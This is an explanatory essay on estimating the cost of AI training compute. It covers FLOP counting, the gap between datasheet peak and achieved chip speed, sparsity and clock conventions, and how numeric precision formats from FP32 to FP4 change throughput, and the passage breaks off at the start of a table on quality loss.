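# Peak and achieved FLOPs, numeric precision and hardware utilization in AI compute cost estimates

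## How a chip's speed and price become a cost per computation

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, nearly all of them multiplications and additions. Companies run them on specialized chips that they buy or rent by the hour. People who study the economics of AI often express the cost as a price per operation, which they use to estimate what a model cost to train and to guess when somebody could afford to train a far more capable one.

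An analyst calculates a chip's cost per operation by dividing dollars by operations. The dollars are usually easier to work out. To estimate the operations, the analyst has to decide how fast the chip runs. The manufacturer's datasheet lists several theoretical top speeds, one for each format for storing numbers, and no real job reaches any of them. For the same chip at the same price, the estimated cost per operation can vary more than tenfold, depending on which speed the analyst picks and how much of it they assume a real job reaches.

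Three early projects made this choice publicly, and later work draws on all of them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, charted the price of graphics chips relative to their theoretical speed in *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) and *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), which most people cite as "AI and Compute", estimated how many operations went into training well-known AI systems. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, posted in 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines* with its estimates "very much in flux", used the falling price of computation to forecast when training a transformative AI would become affordable.

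### Counts and rates

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or one multiplication of numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measure the amount of computation in a training run, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measure a chip's speed, just as miles measure distance and miles per hour measure a car's speed. Multiplying a chip's FLOP/s by the number of seconds it runs gives the number of FLOP it performs.

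Supercomputing has long had separate notation for operations and for operations per second. *Terms*, a lecture slide on the numerical software site Netlib, uses "flops" for the operations and "flop/s" for the rate, and counts an addition or a multiplication as one flop and a division as four. AI writers have been less careful. AI Impacts defines "FLOPS" as a rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, uses "FLOPs" for the total that went into training a model and, in the next sentence, for what a data center can deploy. This confusion is common, and *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes FLOP and FLOP/s instead.

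OpenAI uses "PF" for both a speed and a count in the same line of arithmetic. Its worked example is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. OpenAI multiplies 2 cards by 1.58 × 10^-3 PF, by 5.5 days and by 0.33, and gets 500 PF. The first PF is a speed, 10^15 operations per second, and the second is a count, 10^15 operations. The written line omits the 86,400 seconds in a day, but the answer is correct when they are included. A reader who took 500 PF for a speed would conclude that AlexNet trained on a machine faster than any supercomputer of its day.

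OpenAI's preferred unit, the petaflop/s-day, is safer because, like the kilowatt-hour, its name includes both a rate and a time. It equals 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations (roughly 10^20). According to a footnote to the same analysis, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its numerical precision. An operation on 4-bit numbers therefore counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although a chip can do the 4-bit operation far more cheaply.

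### How many operations a training run takes

A language model's computation can be estimated without knowing anything about the hardware. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer consists mostly of large tables of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. This calculation is called the forward pass, and a trained model needs only this to produce an answer.

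Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the next prediction comes out a little better. Every layer of the network now needs two further calculations, each about the size of the forward one: how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs for its own turn. That comes to another 4 FLOP per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the same ratio of two to one for neural networks in general. The first layer is an exception, since it has no earlier layer to pass anything back to. Altogether:

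training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. The model has 174.6 billion parameters, usually rounded to 175 billion. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Both totals appear in an appendix to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

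The shortcut counts only computation that involves parameters, so it misses the part of attention in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues give implies that these comparisons add a fraction to the shortcut's estimate equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values it keeps for each token). For GPT-3, with a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that is about 1.4 percent. The GPT-3 paper leaves attention out on the grounds that it typically takes less than a tenth of the total computation. For a model with a context of 100,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, the addition is 83 percent, which is too large to leave out.

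The estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. The rule in its plain form is for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to one of these, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion on any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the 13 billion give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would overestimate the compute about thirtyfold. Studies also differ, with less effect, on whether to count the lookup table that turns tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded it, while the later Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, included it. In a model as large as GPT-3, the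 table holds a very small share of the parameters.

### From chips to operations

The other way to get the count starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Peak FLOP/s is the speed a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit on it worked on every clock cycle. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that a real job achieves. As an example, Epoch AI uses both to estimate the training compute of iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's image generator Image GPT. OpenAI had disclosed that iGPT-L trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 30 percent gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

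Two of those inputs, the number format and the utilization, are guesses. OpenAI had not revealed which format it used, so Epoch AI inferred 16-bit from the model's size, its date and the fact that a company had built it. For utilization, Epoch AI chose 30 percent, the low end of its usual range of 30 to 40 percent, because it reasoned that the V100's fastest circuits are hard to keep busy. Both guesses are sensible, but the utilization is arguably good to only one significant figure, so giving the answer to two overstates its precision.

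The guess about format was necessary because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *Peak FLOPS* lists the peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, as 66.9 trillion FLOP/s in the 32-bit format FP32 on its ordinary arithmetic units and about 989 trillion in the 16-bit format BF16 on its tensor cores, which are special circuits for multiplying small matrices. The second figure is nearly 15 times the first. A trend line that changes format will therefore mix real progress with the change of format. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticizes "Huang's law", a popular rule of thumb for how quickly Nvidia's chips improve, for combining speeds in formats from 16-bit down to 4-bit.

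### From an hour's rent to a price per operation

With a rental price in hand, the rest is short:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a round number for illustration, and a training job achieves 40 percent of the chip's BF16 peak. The chip then does about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^18 over the 3,600 seconds in an hour, so a dollar buys 7.1 × 10^17 operations. At that rate, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 training operations would cost about $440,000. The job would take about 220,000 chip-hours, or nine days on a thousand chips.

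The formula only multiplies and divides, so an error in any factor changes the answer by the same factor. Leaving out utilization here makes computation look two and a half times cheaper than it is. The utilization figure must also count the same operations as the 6-FLOP rule, which includes only those the model mathematically requires. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) does this. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) also counts work that the chip repeats to save memory, so it can be higher.

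Many price series start from a chip's purchase price and report FLOP/s per dollar, or the inverse. Lennart Heim notes in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) that this measure commonly ignores the cost of running the hardware. Converting FLOP/s per dollar into total FLOP per dollar also requires assuming how long the chip will be in service.

Assumptions can outweigh every other factor in a cost estimate. The cheapest card that AI Impacts found, from 2017, cost $0.03 per billion FLOP/s of peak 32-bit performance. *AI and Compute*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that shares its title with OpenAI's analysis, gives three years as the conventional lifespan for AI chips. Three years of nonstop work at peak would yield about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, more than four times what the rented H100 delivered above. But the two figures aren't directly comparable.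 The 2017 card's figure assumes perfect utilization, free electricity and no server cost, while the H100's rent covers power and the server, and its speed is already set 60 percent below peak.

### Why forecasters want the number

To make a compute-based forecast, an analyst estimates how many operations it would take to train an AI system of some specified power, and then the year in which somebody could afford that many. In Cotra's version, as Epoch AI summarizes it, the date depends on three trends: computation gets cheaper, budgets grow, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. In an invented example that uses only the price trend, the system needs 10^30 FLOP and the largest budget anyone will approve is $1 billion, so a dollar has to buy 10^21 FLOP, about 1,400 times what it bought in the H100 example. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) found that FLOP/s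 per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, and at that pace a 1,400-fold improvement takes 26 years. If the starting figure for FLOP per dollar was ten times too high, because the analyst used the wrong number format or forgot utilization, the wait becomes 34 years, eight years longer.

A tenfold error in the price per operation shifts a forecast by eight years if only prices change. The shift is smaller if budgets and algorithms improve as well. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate, based on Epoch AI's data, that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, has lately grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by about one year. CSET likewise found that even large errors in the estimated chip supply only slightly moved the dates in its extrapolation of AI's demand for chips. Errors in the price per operation therefore matter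 most in forecasts that expect slow growth.

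## What the peak figure on a datasheet counts

Manufacturers calculate a chip's peak speed rather than measure it:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × FLOP per unit per cycle × clock speed

A cycle is the chip's basic time step, and the clock speed is the number of cycles per second. AI Impacts quotes a worked example from Nvidia's developer forum for the K40, a data center chip from 2013. The K40 has 15 processor blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, and each block has 64 units for double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. Each unit can finish 2 FLOP per cycle, and the clock runs at 745 MHz, or 745 million cycles per second:

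15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million = 1.43 trillion FLOP/s

Nvidia's K40 datasheet lists the same 1.43 trillion. It also lists 4.29 trillion for single precision (32-bit), which follows from the same formula using the chip's 2,880 single-precision units instead of its 960 double-precision units.

### One instruction, two operations

The 2 in the formula comes from the fused multiply-add (FMA), a single instruction that calculates a × b + c. Nvidia counts it as two FLOP because it does one multiplication and one addition. A program can reach the peak only if every instruction is an FMA. A program that only does additions can reach at most half the peak, because each addition takes up the slot of an FMA but counts as one FLOP.

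Neural networks suit this convention well, because nearly all their arithmetic comes in such pairs. The 6-FLOP rule for training counts the same way.

Estimates are off by a factor of two when a model's computation is counted in multiply-adds but the chip's speed counts each multiply-add as two FLOPs. Some researchers report computation in multiply-adds, and Epoch AI warns that some profilers, which count a model's operations, treat a multiply-add as one FLOP. GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.57 × 10^23 multiply-adds. An analyst who divides the second number by a chip speed in FLOP/s will get a cost of $220,000 instead of $440,000 at the H100 rent assumed earlier. In a utilization estimate, the same mistake makes 40 percent of peak look like 20 percent, which is hard to catch because both figures are believable.

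In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim noted the same confusion but doubted that it mattered much for long-run trends. Training compute was then doubling about every six months, so a twofold error moved a point on the trend by only about six months. The same error would still put the cost estimate for a single model off by a factor of two.

AI Impacts labels one of its price series "FMA FLOPS", meaning speeds that include tensor cores. The label can be confusing because the peak figure for the ordinary units also assumes FMAs. Operations are counted the same way in both cases, and the label only indicates that tensor cores are included.

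### Speeds that apply only to matrix multiplication

Tensor cores raise the middle term of the formula. An ordinary unit does one FMA per cycle. In 16-bit arithmetic, a tensor core in the A100, Nvidia's data center chip of 2020, does 256, according to Nvidia (2020). The H100's does 512, as Glenn Lockwood notes in *Peak FLOPS*. The published peaks follow from there:

| Chip | Tensor cores | FLOP per core per cycle | Clock | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s |
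|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 432 | 512 | 1,410 MHz | 312 |
| H100 PCIe | 456 | 1,024 | 1,620 MHz | 756 |
| H100 SXM | 528 | 1,024 | 1,830 MHz | 989 |

The last two rows are both H100s. The PCIe version is a plug-in card, and the SXM version is a module for specialized servers, with more working cores and a faster clock. If a paper mentions only training on H100s, the assumed peak could be off by nearly a third, in addition to any error in estimating utilization.

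The formula also needs the right number of operations per cycle, which is not always easy to find. For tensor cores, it can differ even between Nvidia chips of the same generation. In *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user applied the A100's rate to the RTX A6000, a workstation card from the same generation, and got 309.7 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's figure was 154.8 trillion.

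Tensor cores only multiply matrices and add up the results. The chip's ordinary units do everything else, including the simple functions that a network applies between its matrix multiplications, and these units are far slower. On an A100 they reach 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. If one operation in every hundred runs on them while the tensor cores are idle, the average speed is 1 ÷ (0.99/312 + 0.01/19.5), or about 271 trillion FLOP/s, which is 13 percent below the tensor cores' peak of 312 trillion.

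The matrices also need suitable dimensions. Epoch AI gives the example that some dimensions may need to be multiples of 8. Its guide assumes that many models won't meet such requirements, and suggests either lowering the utilization estimate or using the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed, which on the A100 is 78 trillion FLOP per second, a quarter of the tensor-core figure. That seems too pessimistic for large language models, because their developers have good reason to choose dimensions that meet the requirements. GPT-3's width of 12,288, for instance, is a multiple of 8.

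### Zeros that count as work

Since the A100, Nvidia has published a second set of peaks, "with sparsity", that are twice as high. They apply when at least two of every four neighboring weights in a matrix are zero. The chip stores only the other two and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. Nvidia counts the skipped operations toward these peaks, although, as Lockwood explains, the chip does no more arithmetic than before.

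Training rarely produces weights in this pattern. Nvidia's recipe is to train the network with all its weights, set half of them to zero, then train a little more to recover the lost accuracy. The faster arithmetic is meant for inference (running the finished model). To speed up training, the zeros would have to be there from early on, and in 2020 Nvidia described doing this without losing accuracy as an active research area. Epoch AI's guide treats the sparse figures as relevant only to inference.

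Nvidia's A100 datasheet lists 16-bit peak performance without and with sparsity as "312 TFLOPS | 624 TFLOPS*", where TFLOPS means trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia (2022) also gave both figures when it announced the H100, with preliminary values of 1,000 and 2,000 TFLOPS. But Nvidia's H100 product page lists only one 16-bit figure, 1,979 TFLOPS, marked with an asterisk. According to a footnote in one H100 datasheet, Nvidia (2024), the starred figures are half as high without sparsity.

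So someone who copies the first 16-bit number from each chip's page will conclude that the H100 is 6.3 times as fast as the A100, when the like-for-like ratio is 3.2. The H100 page does list 989, but as the sparse figure for TF32, a format with fewer bits than FP32. The same page advertises "one petaflop" in TF32 "with zero code changes". Without sparsity the TF32 peak is about half a petaflop, and getting the zeros that sparsity needs into a model requires considerable changes.

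Careful analysts use the lower number, called the dense peak. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* halves Nvidia's published sparse figures before comparing them with AMD's own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) also counts only dense speeds.

### Why one chip falls short of its own peak

Even a dense matrix multiplication of a convenient shape, running alone on a single chip, runs below peak, partly because of the clock speed. Chips have a base clock and a higher boost clock, which they hold only while power and temperature allow. Nvidia's peak figures for the A100 are based on its boost clock of 1,410 MHz. Lockwood reports that an A100 at its power limit sustained 1,305 MHz on a supercomputing benchmark, and that its base clock is 1,095 MHz. At those two speeds, the formula gives 16-bit peaks of 289 trillion and 242 trillion operations per second, respectively,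 instead of 312 trillion.

The choice of clock has also changed over time. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K40* lists boost clocks of 810 and 875 MHz for the K40, but Nvidia's peak figure of 1.43 trillion uses the base clock of 745 MHz. At 875 MHz the figure would have been 1.68 trillion, 17 percent higher. A price series that runs from the K40 to the A100 therefore includes a small improvement that comes only from the change in convention. The clock can also differ within one datasheet. Modal, a cloud computing company, derives the H100's 32-bit peak of 66.9 trillion from a clock of 1,980 MHz, while the same chip's tensor-core peak is based on 1,830 MHz. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, part of the documentation for a profiling tool, warns that peaks calculated at the maximum clock may not be realistic for all workloads.

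Power limits can also make a chip's speed depend on the numbers it multiplies. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, cites a Colfax Research test on an H100 PCIe. Replacing random inputs with a random mix of +1 and −1 raised the speed from about 530 to 630 trillion FLOP/s, with no change to the code. This is probably because circuits use energy when bits flip between 0 and 1, and simpler numbers flip fewer bits, so the chip can run at a higher clock speed on the same power.

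A chip also falls short of its peak when the matrices are small. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP and requires reading or writing at least 3n² numbers in memory. At 2 bytes per number, that is at most n/3 FLOP per byte moved. The H100 SXM can do 989 trillion FLOP/s but move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 295 FLOP per byte to reach its peak. With matrices smaller than about 890 on a side, the tensor cores are idle some of the time, even if the program moves each number only once.

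Larger matrices can still divide unevenly. The chip cuts the result into tiles and distributes them across its 132 streaming multiprocessors. If each multiprocessor processes one tile at a time, 132 tiles take one round, but 133 tiles take two, and 131 multiprocessors are idle during the second round.

Published measurements put the combined loss at very roughly a fifth to a third. In *Full performance of an H100*, a cloud customer, tugot17, got at most 760 trillion FLOP/s from an H100 SXM, or 77 percent of peak. Colfax's best result, 630 trillion, was 84 percent of the roughly 750 trillion peak of its PCIe card. That percentage may be too high, since 630 is also the speed the card reached with the easy inputs, and 530 would be 71 percent. Mistakenly dividing 630 by the SXM version's peak of 989 trillion would give 64 percent. These few tests cover only one model of chip, so they give only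 a rough ceiling.

Older chips also fell short of their peak figures. A datasheet from Nvidia (2013) gives measured speeds for double-precision matrix multiplication of 410 billion FLOP/s on the M2090 and more than 1,000 billion on the K20. Those are 63 percent and at least 85 percent of the peaks that AnandTech lists.

AMD has started to publish measured speeds alongside its peak figures. In *Posts by Ben Sander*, a series on the company's technical blog, Sander defines "max-achievable FLOPs" as the highest speed a chip sustains over a range of matrix sizes. He argues that the gap between this speed and the peak has widened as chips have become more specialized for machine learning. In October 2026 he added "typical attained FLOPs", an average over a set of matrix sizes that the tester must choose in advance. This average is closer to what a buyer wants to know, since a real model can't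 always use the size that suits the chip best.

Datasheet figures still need independent testing. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing AMD's MI300X, which should have had a huge advantage over the H100 based on its specifications. They concluded that the specifications did not represent the performance a user could expect.

### Supercomputers have a standard pair of numbers

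The Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists two speeds for each machine. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, and Rmax is the speed the machine reached on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing Rmax by Rpeak gives the fraction of its peak that a machine reached on Linpack.

Even this ratio is less reliable than it looks, because the organization that submits a result decides how to calculate Rpeak. Lockwood reports that for A100 machines Nvidia used the sustained clock of 1,305 MHz, while the supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used the base clock of 1,095 MHz. Using a lower clock reduces Rpeak and makes the machine appear more efficient. An A100 that achieves 14 trillion FLOP/s on the benchmark would be at 92 percent of peak using the base clock, 78 percent using the sustained clock and 72 percent using the boost clock.

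AI chips have no equally standard pair of measured and theoretical figures. The nearest equivalent is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, in which companies report how long their hardware takes to train particular models. Heim likes these results because the times already reflect utilization, memory delays and the difficulty of splitting work between chips. Multiplying the time by the number of chips and the hourly rent per chip gives the price of a fixed piece of training without counting FLOP. But MLPerf doesn't report measured FLOP/s alongside the theoretical peak, so an analyst who wants to compare them has to work out how many operations the training took and look up the peak separately. Companies also choose whether to take part, and Pilz and colleagues consider both MLPerf and the Top500 too incomplete for analyzing trends.

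Their own dataset of AI supercomputers uses the advertised peak of each chip, added up over the whole machine. For xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, 200,000 chips at 989 trillion FLOP/s each give 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A footnote lists Summit, the leader in 2019, at 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but its 27,648 V100s at 125 trillion FLOP/s each come to 3.5 × 10^18. The smaller figure must be right, since the paper also reports that Colossus is more than 50 times as fast as Summit.

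## How number precision changes throughput and price

An H100 costs the same to rent whichever number format it runs. In the earlier example, a dollar bought 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP in BF16. The same dollar would buy 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in FP8, but only about a thirtieth of that, 4.8 × 10^16, in FP32 on the chip's ordinary units. An analyst therefore has to know which format a developer used to pick the right figure. These figures don't account for whether lower-precision operations train a model as well as higher-precision ones.

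### Sign, exponent and fraction

A floating-point number has three parts. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits hold a power of two, which sets the rough size of the number, and the fraction bits (or mantissa) hold its digits:

value = ± 2^exponent × (1 + fraction)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1. In an 8-bit format with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, the largest number is 2^8 × 1.75, or 448, and the next largest is 2^8 × 1.625, or 416. The format has no values between them, so a chip converting 430 to this format rounds it to 416.

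More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on low-precision training, lists the bits in the common formats. The table shows these counts without the sign bit, which every format has.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Steps between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 8,388,608 |
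| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 1,024 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 128 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 1,024 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

TF32 has only 19 bits, despite its name. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 fraction bits cut off, so it has the same range but much coarser steps. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but a narrower range.

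Nvidia, Arm and Intel jointly proposed the two FP8 formats in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022). The paper recommends E4M3 for a model's weights and activations (the values passed from layer to layer) and E5M2 for gradients, which are used to update the weights.

FP4 can represent only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It works for neural networks only because small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes Nvidia's version, NVFP4, in which each block of 16 numbers has its own 8-bit scale. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. With a scale of 0.005, it is stored as 6. Another number in the block, 0.012, becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and is read back as 0.010. MXFP4, an open-standard alternative, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. With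 the block scales included, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 takes 4.25.

### Why fewer bits buy more operations

A chip multiplies two fractions digit by digit, much as people do long multiplication. An FP32 fraction has 24 binary digits, counting the leading 1, so a simple multiplier needs 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. FP16 needs 121, BF16 needs 64, E4M3 needs 16 and FP4 needs 4. More of the smaller multipliers fit on the same area of silicon.

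The gain for the whole chip is much smaller than those numbers, because the chip also needs adders, wiring and memory, and it still adds up the products in a wider format. Memory traffic falls in proportion to the number of bits in each value. An H100 can read 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers per second from memory or 3.35 trillion 8-bit ones, so memory keeps pace with the faster multipliers.

The next table gives Nvidia's peak speeds in trillion FLOP/s, without sparsity. The FP32 row is for the ordinary units, and the other rows are for tensor cores. The V100 figures come from Nvidia (2019), and those for Rubin, the newest generation, come from Nvidia's current product page. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* puts Rubin's FP4 training speed at 3.5 times that of Blackwell, the previous generation, so Blackwell's is about 10,000. Blackwell's 16-bit and FP8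 speeds follow from ratios in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*.

| Format | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 SXM (2022) | Blackwell, in GB200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 66.9 | about 80 | 130 |
| TF32 | – | 156 | 495 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 125 (FP16 only) | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | – | – | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | – | – | – | 10,000 | 35,000 |

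On the V100, moving from FP32 to the tensor cores raises peak throughput eightfold, but only part of that gain comes from using fewer bits. The V100's ordinary units reach 31.4 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, twice their FP32 speed, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. The other factor of four comes from the tensor cores' design. On the A100, speed differs even between formats with the same number of bits. According to Nvidia's specifications, its ordinary units reach 78 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 but only 39 trillion in BF16, although both are 16-bit formats.

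The speed gap between the slowest and fastest formats has widened with every generation, from a factor of 8 on the V100 to 30 on the H100 and about 270 on Rubin. Until recently, halving the number of bits in a tensor-core format doubled its speed, but Rubin's FP8 peak is more than four times its 16-bit peak because Nvidia put most of the new generation's gains into the narrow formats. From Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew by a factor of 1.6 and FP8 speed by a factor of 3.5, so a price trend across the two generations depends on which format is used to compare them.

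Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin is even higher, at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for FP4 inference, but a footnote on the product page marks it as a sparse figure. The fivefold inference gain over Blackwell that Tom's Hardware reports therefore compares Rubin's sparse speed with Blackwell's dense speed.

Walter and Gasca Meza (2020), in *Your ML workloads cheaper and faster with the latest GPUs*, trained Google's translation model GNMT on several chips that Google rents out. Training took 244 hours and cost about $228 on a K80, an older chip without fast 16-bit arithmetic. On a V100 with mixed precision, it took 13 hours and cost 15 percent as much, although those figures imply that the V100 rented for nearly three times as much per hour. Because both the chip and the number format changed, the comparison can't show how much of the saving came from precision alone.

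### How mixed-precision training works

Developers don't simply switch a whole training run to 16-bit numbers. As Walter and Gasca Meza warn, a network that trains entirely in FP16 may never reach the accuracy it should. The usual solution is mixed precision, which uses narrow numbers for the multiplications and wide ones where small errors would build up. One training step in FP16 goes like this:

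1. The software keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and makes an FP16 copy for the step.
2. The tensor cores multiply FP16 weights by FP16 activations and add up the products in FP32.
3. The software multiplies the loss (the measure of the model's error) by a constant such as 1,024, then runs the backward pass, again with FP16 multiplications.
4. It converts the resulting gradients to FP32 and divides them by the same constant.
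5. It uses them to update the FP32 master copy.

Training uses the master copy because each update changes the weights by tiny amounts. Between 1 and 2, neighboring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a weight is 1 and each update adds 0.0001, the result rounds back to 1 every time. Ten thousand updates should double the weight, but in FP16 it would still be 1.

Sums in FP16 have a similar problem. Above 2,048, neighboring FP16 numbers are 2 apart, so a running total that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048. A single output of a large matrix multiplication can be the sum of more than ten thousand products, so the tensor cores add in FP32.

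Step 3, loss scaling, protects small gradients. FP16 rounds a gradient of 10^-8 to zero. Multiplying the loss by 1,024 multiplies every gradient by 1,024, which raises this one to about 10^-5, a value FP16 can represent. If the multiplier is too large, some gradients overflow, and the software skips that update and tries a smaller multiplier. BF16 has the same range as FP32 and generally needs no loss scaling, which is a large part of its appeal.

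FP8 training works similarly, but with more careful scaling. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) describes the usual method, in which software converts numbers to FP8 just before a matrix multiplication and gets the results in a wider format. FP8's range is so narrow that one scaling constant for the whole model often isn't enough, so Micikevicius and colleagues give each tensor (a matrix or other array of numbers) its own scale. When a number overflows, they clip it to the largest FP8 value, because skipping the update every time would discard too many of them.

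FP4 needs additional techniques. Nvidia's method in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* includes stochastic rounding for gradients, which rounds 2.4 to 2 about 60 percent of the time and to 3 about 40 percent of the time. This makes individual results noisier but keeps the average correct, whereas ordinary rounding would lose the 0.4 every time. Nvidia also uses a mathematical transform to mix the numbers in some blocks, so that one very large value doesn't cause all its neighbors to round to zero.

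Training diverged when Nvidia ran every linear layer in FP4. (Linear layers do the matrix multiplications that the 6-FLOP rule counts.) In its 12-billion-parameter test model, Nvidia left 16 percent of them in BF16, which reduces the speedup considerably. On a Blackwell chip, FP4 is four times as fast as BF16, but if 16 percent of the operations run at BF16 speed, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.16 + 0.84/4), or 2.7 times. On Rubin, where FP4 is nearly nine times as fast as BF16, the same mix would be only 3.9 times as fast, so utilization measured against the FP4 peak could not exceed 45 percent even if the chip were never idle. Nvidia suggests FP8 as an alternative to BF16 for the sensitive layers, which would recover most of the loss on Rubin.

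### When each format became normal

An analyst who doesn't know a model's number format can often guess it from the model's date. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* dates hardware support for FP16 arithmetic in Nvidia's ordinary units to 2016 and the first tensor cores to 2017. Software support came a little later. By February 2020, Walter and Gasca Meza recommended mixed precision to Google's customers as routine, and a setting in TensorFlow applied it automatically. The A100 brought BF16 to Nvidia's tensor cores the same year. FP32 is therefore a reasonable guess for a large model from 2016 but not for one from 2020.

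FP8 training took longer to become common than some early accounts suggest. *FP8-LM* (2023) described the industry as moving to 8-bit training, but a year later *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) still gave BF16 as the format of leading models such as Meta's Llama 3. The turning point was DeepSeek-V3, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8 and released in December 2024. By September 2025 Nvidia was calling FP8 training widely adopted, and it based its own FP8 comparison run partly on DeepSeek's method. If the developer of a 2025 model hasn't revealed the format, BF16 and FP8 are both plausible, and on an H100 the assumed peak is twice as high for FP8.

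Training in FP4 is newer, and the largest public examples are Nvidia's own. In 2025, the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active on any token, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, training Ultra took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 21 times as many as GPT-3. Nvidia sells the chips that make FP4 fast, so it has an interest in showing that FP4 training works, but it has published the models and training recipes for others to examine.

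### What lower precision costs in quality

The usual test is to train the same model in two number formats and compare the loss, where lower is better. The gaps below are percentages of the loss.

| Source | Model | Tokens | Format | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
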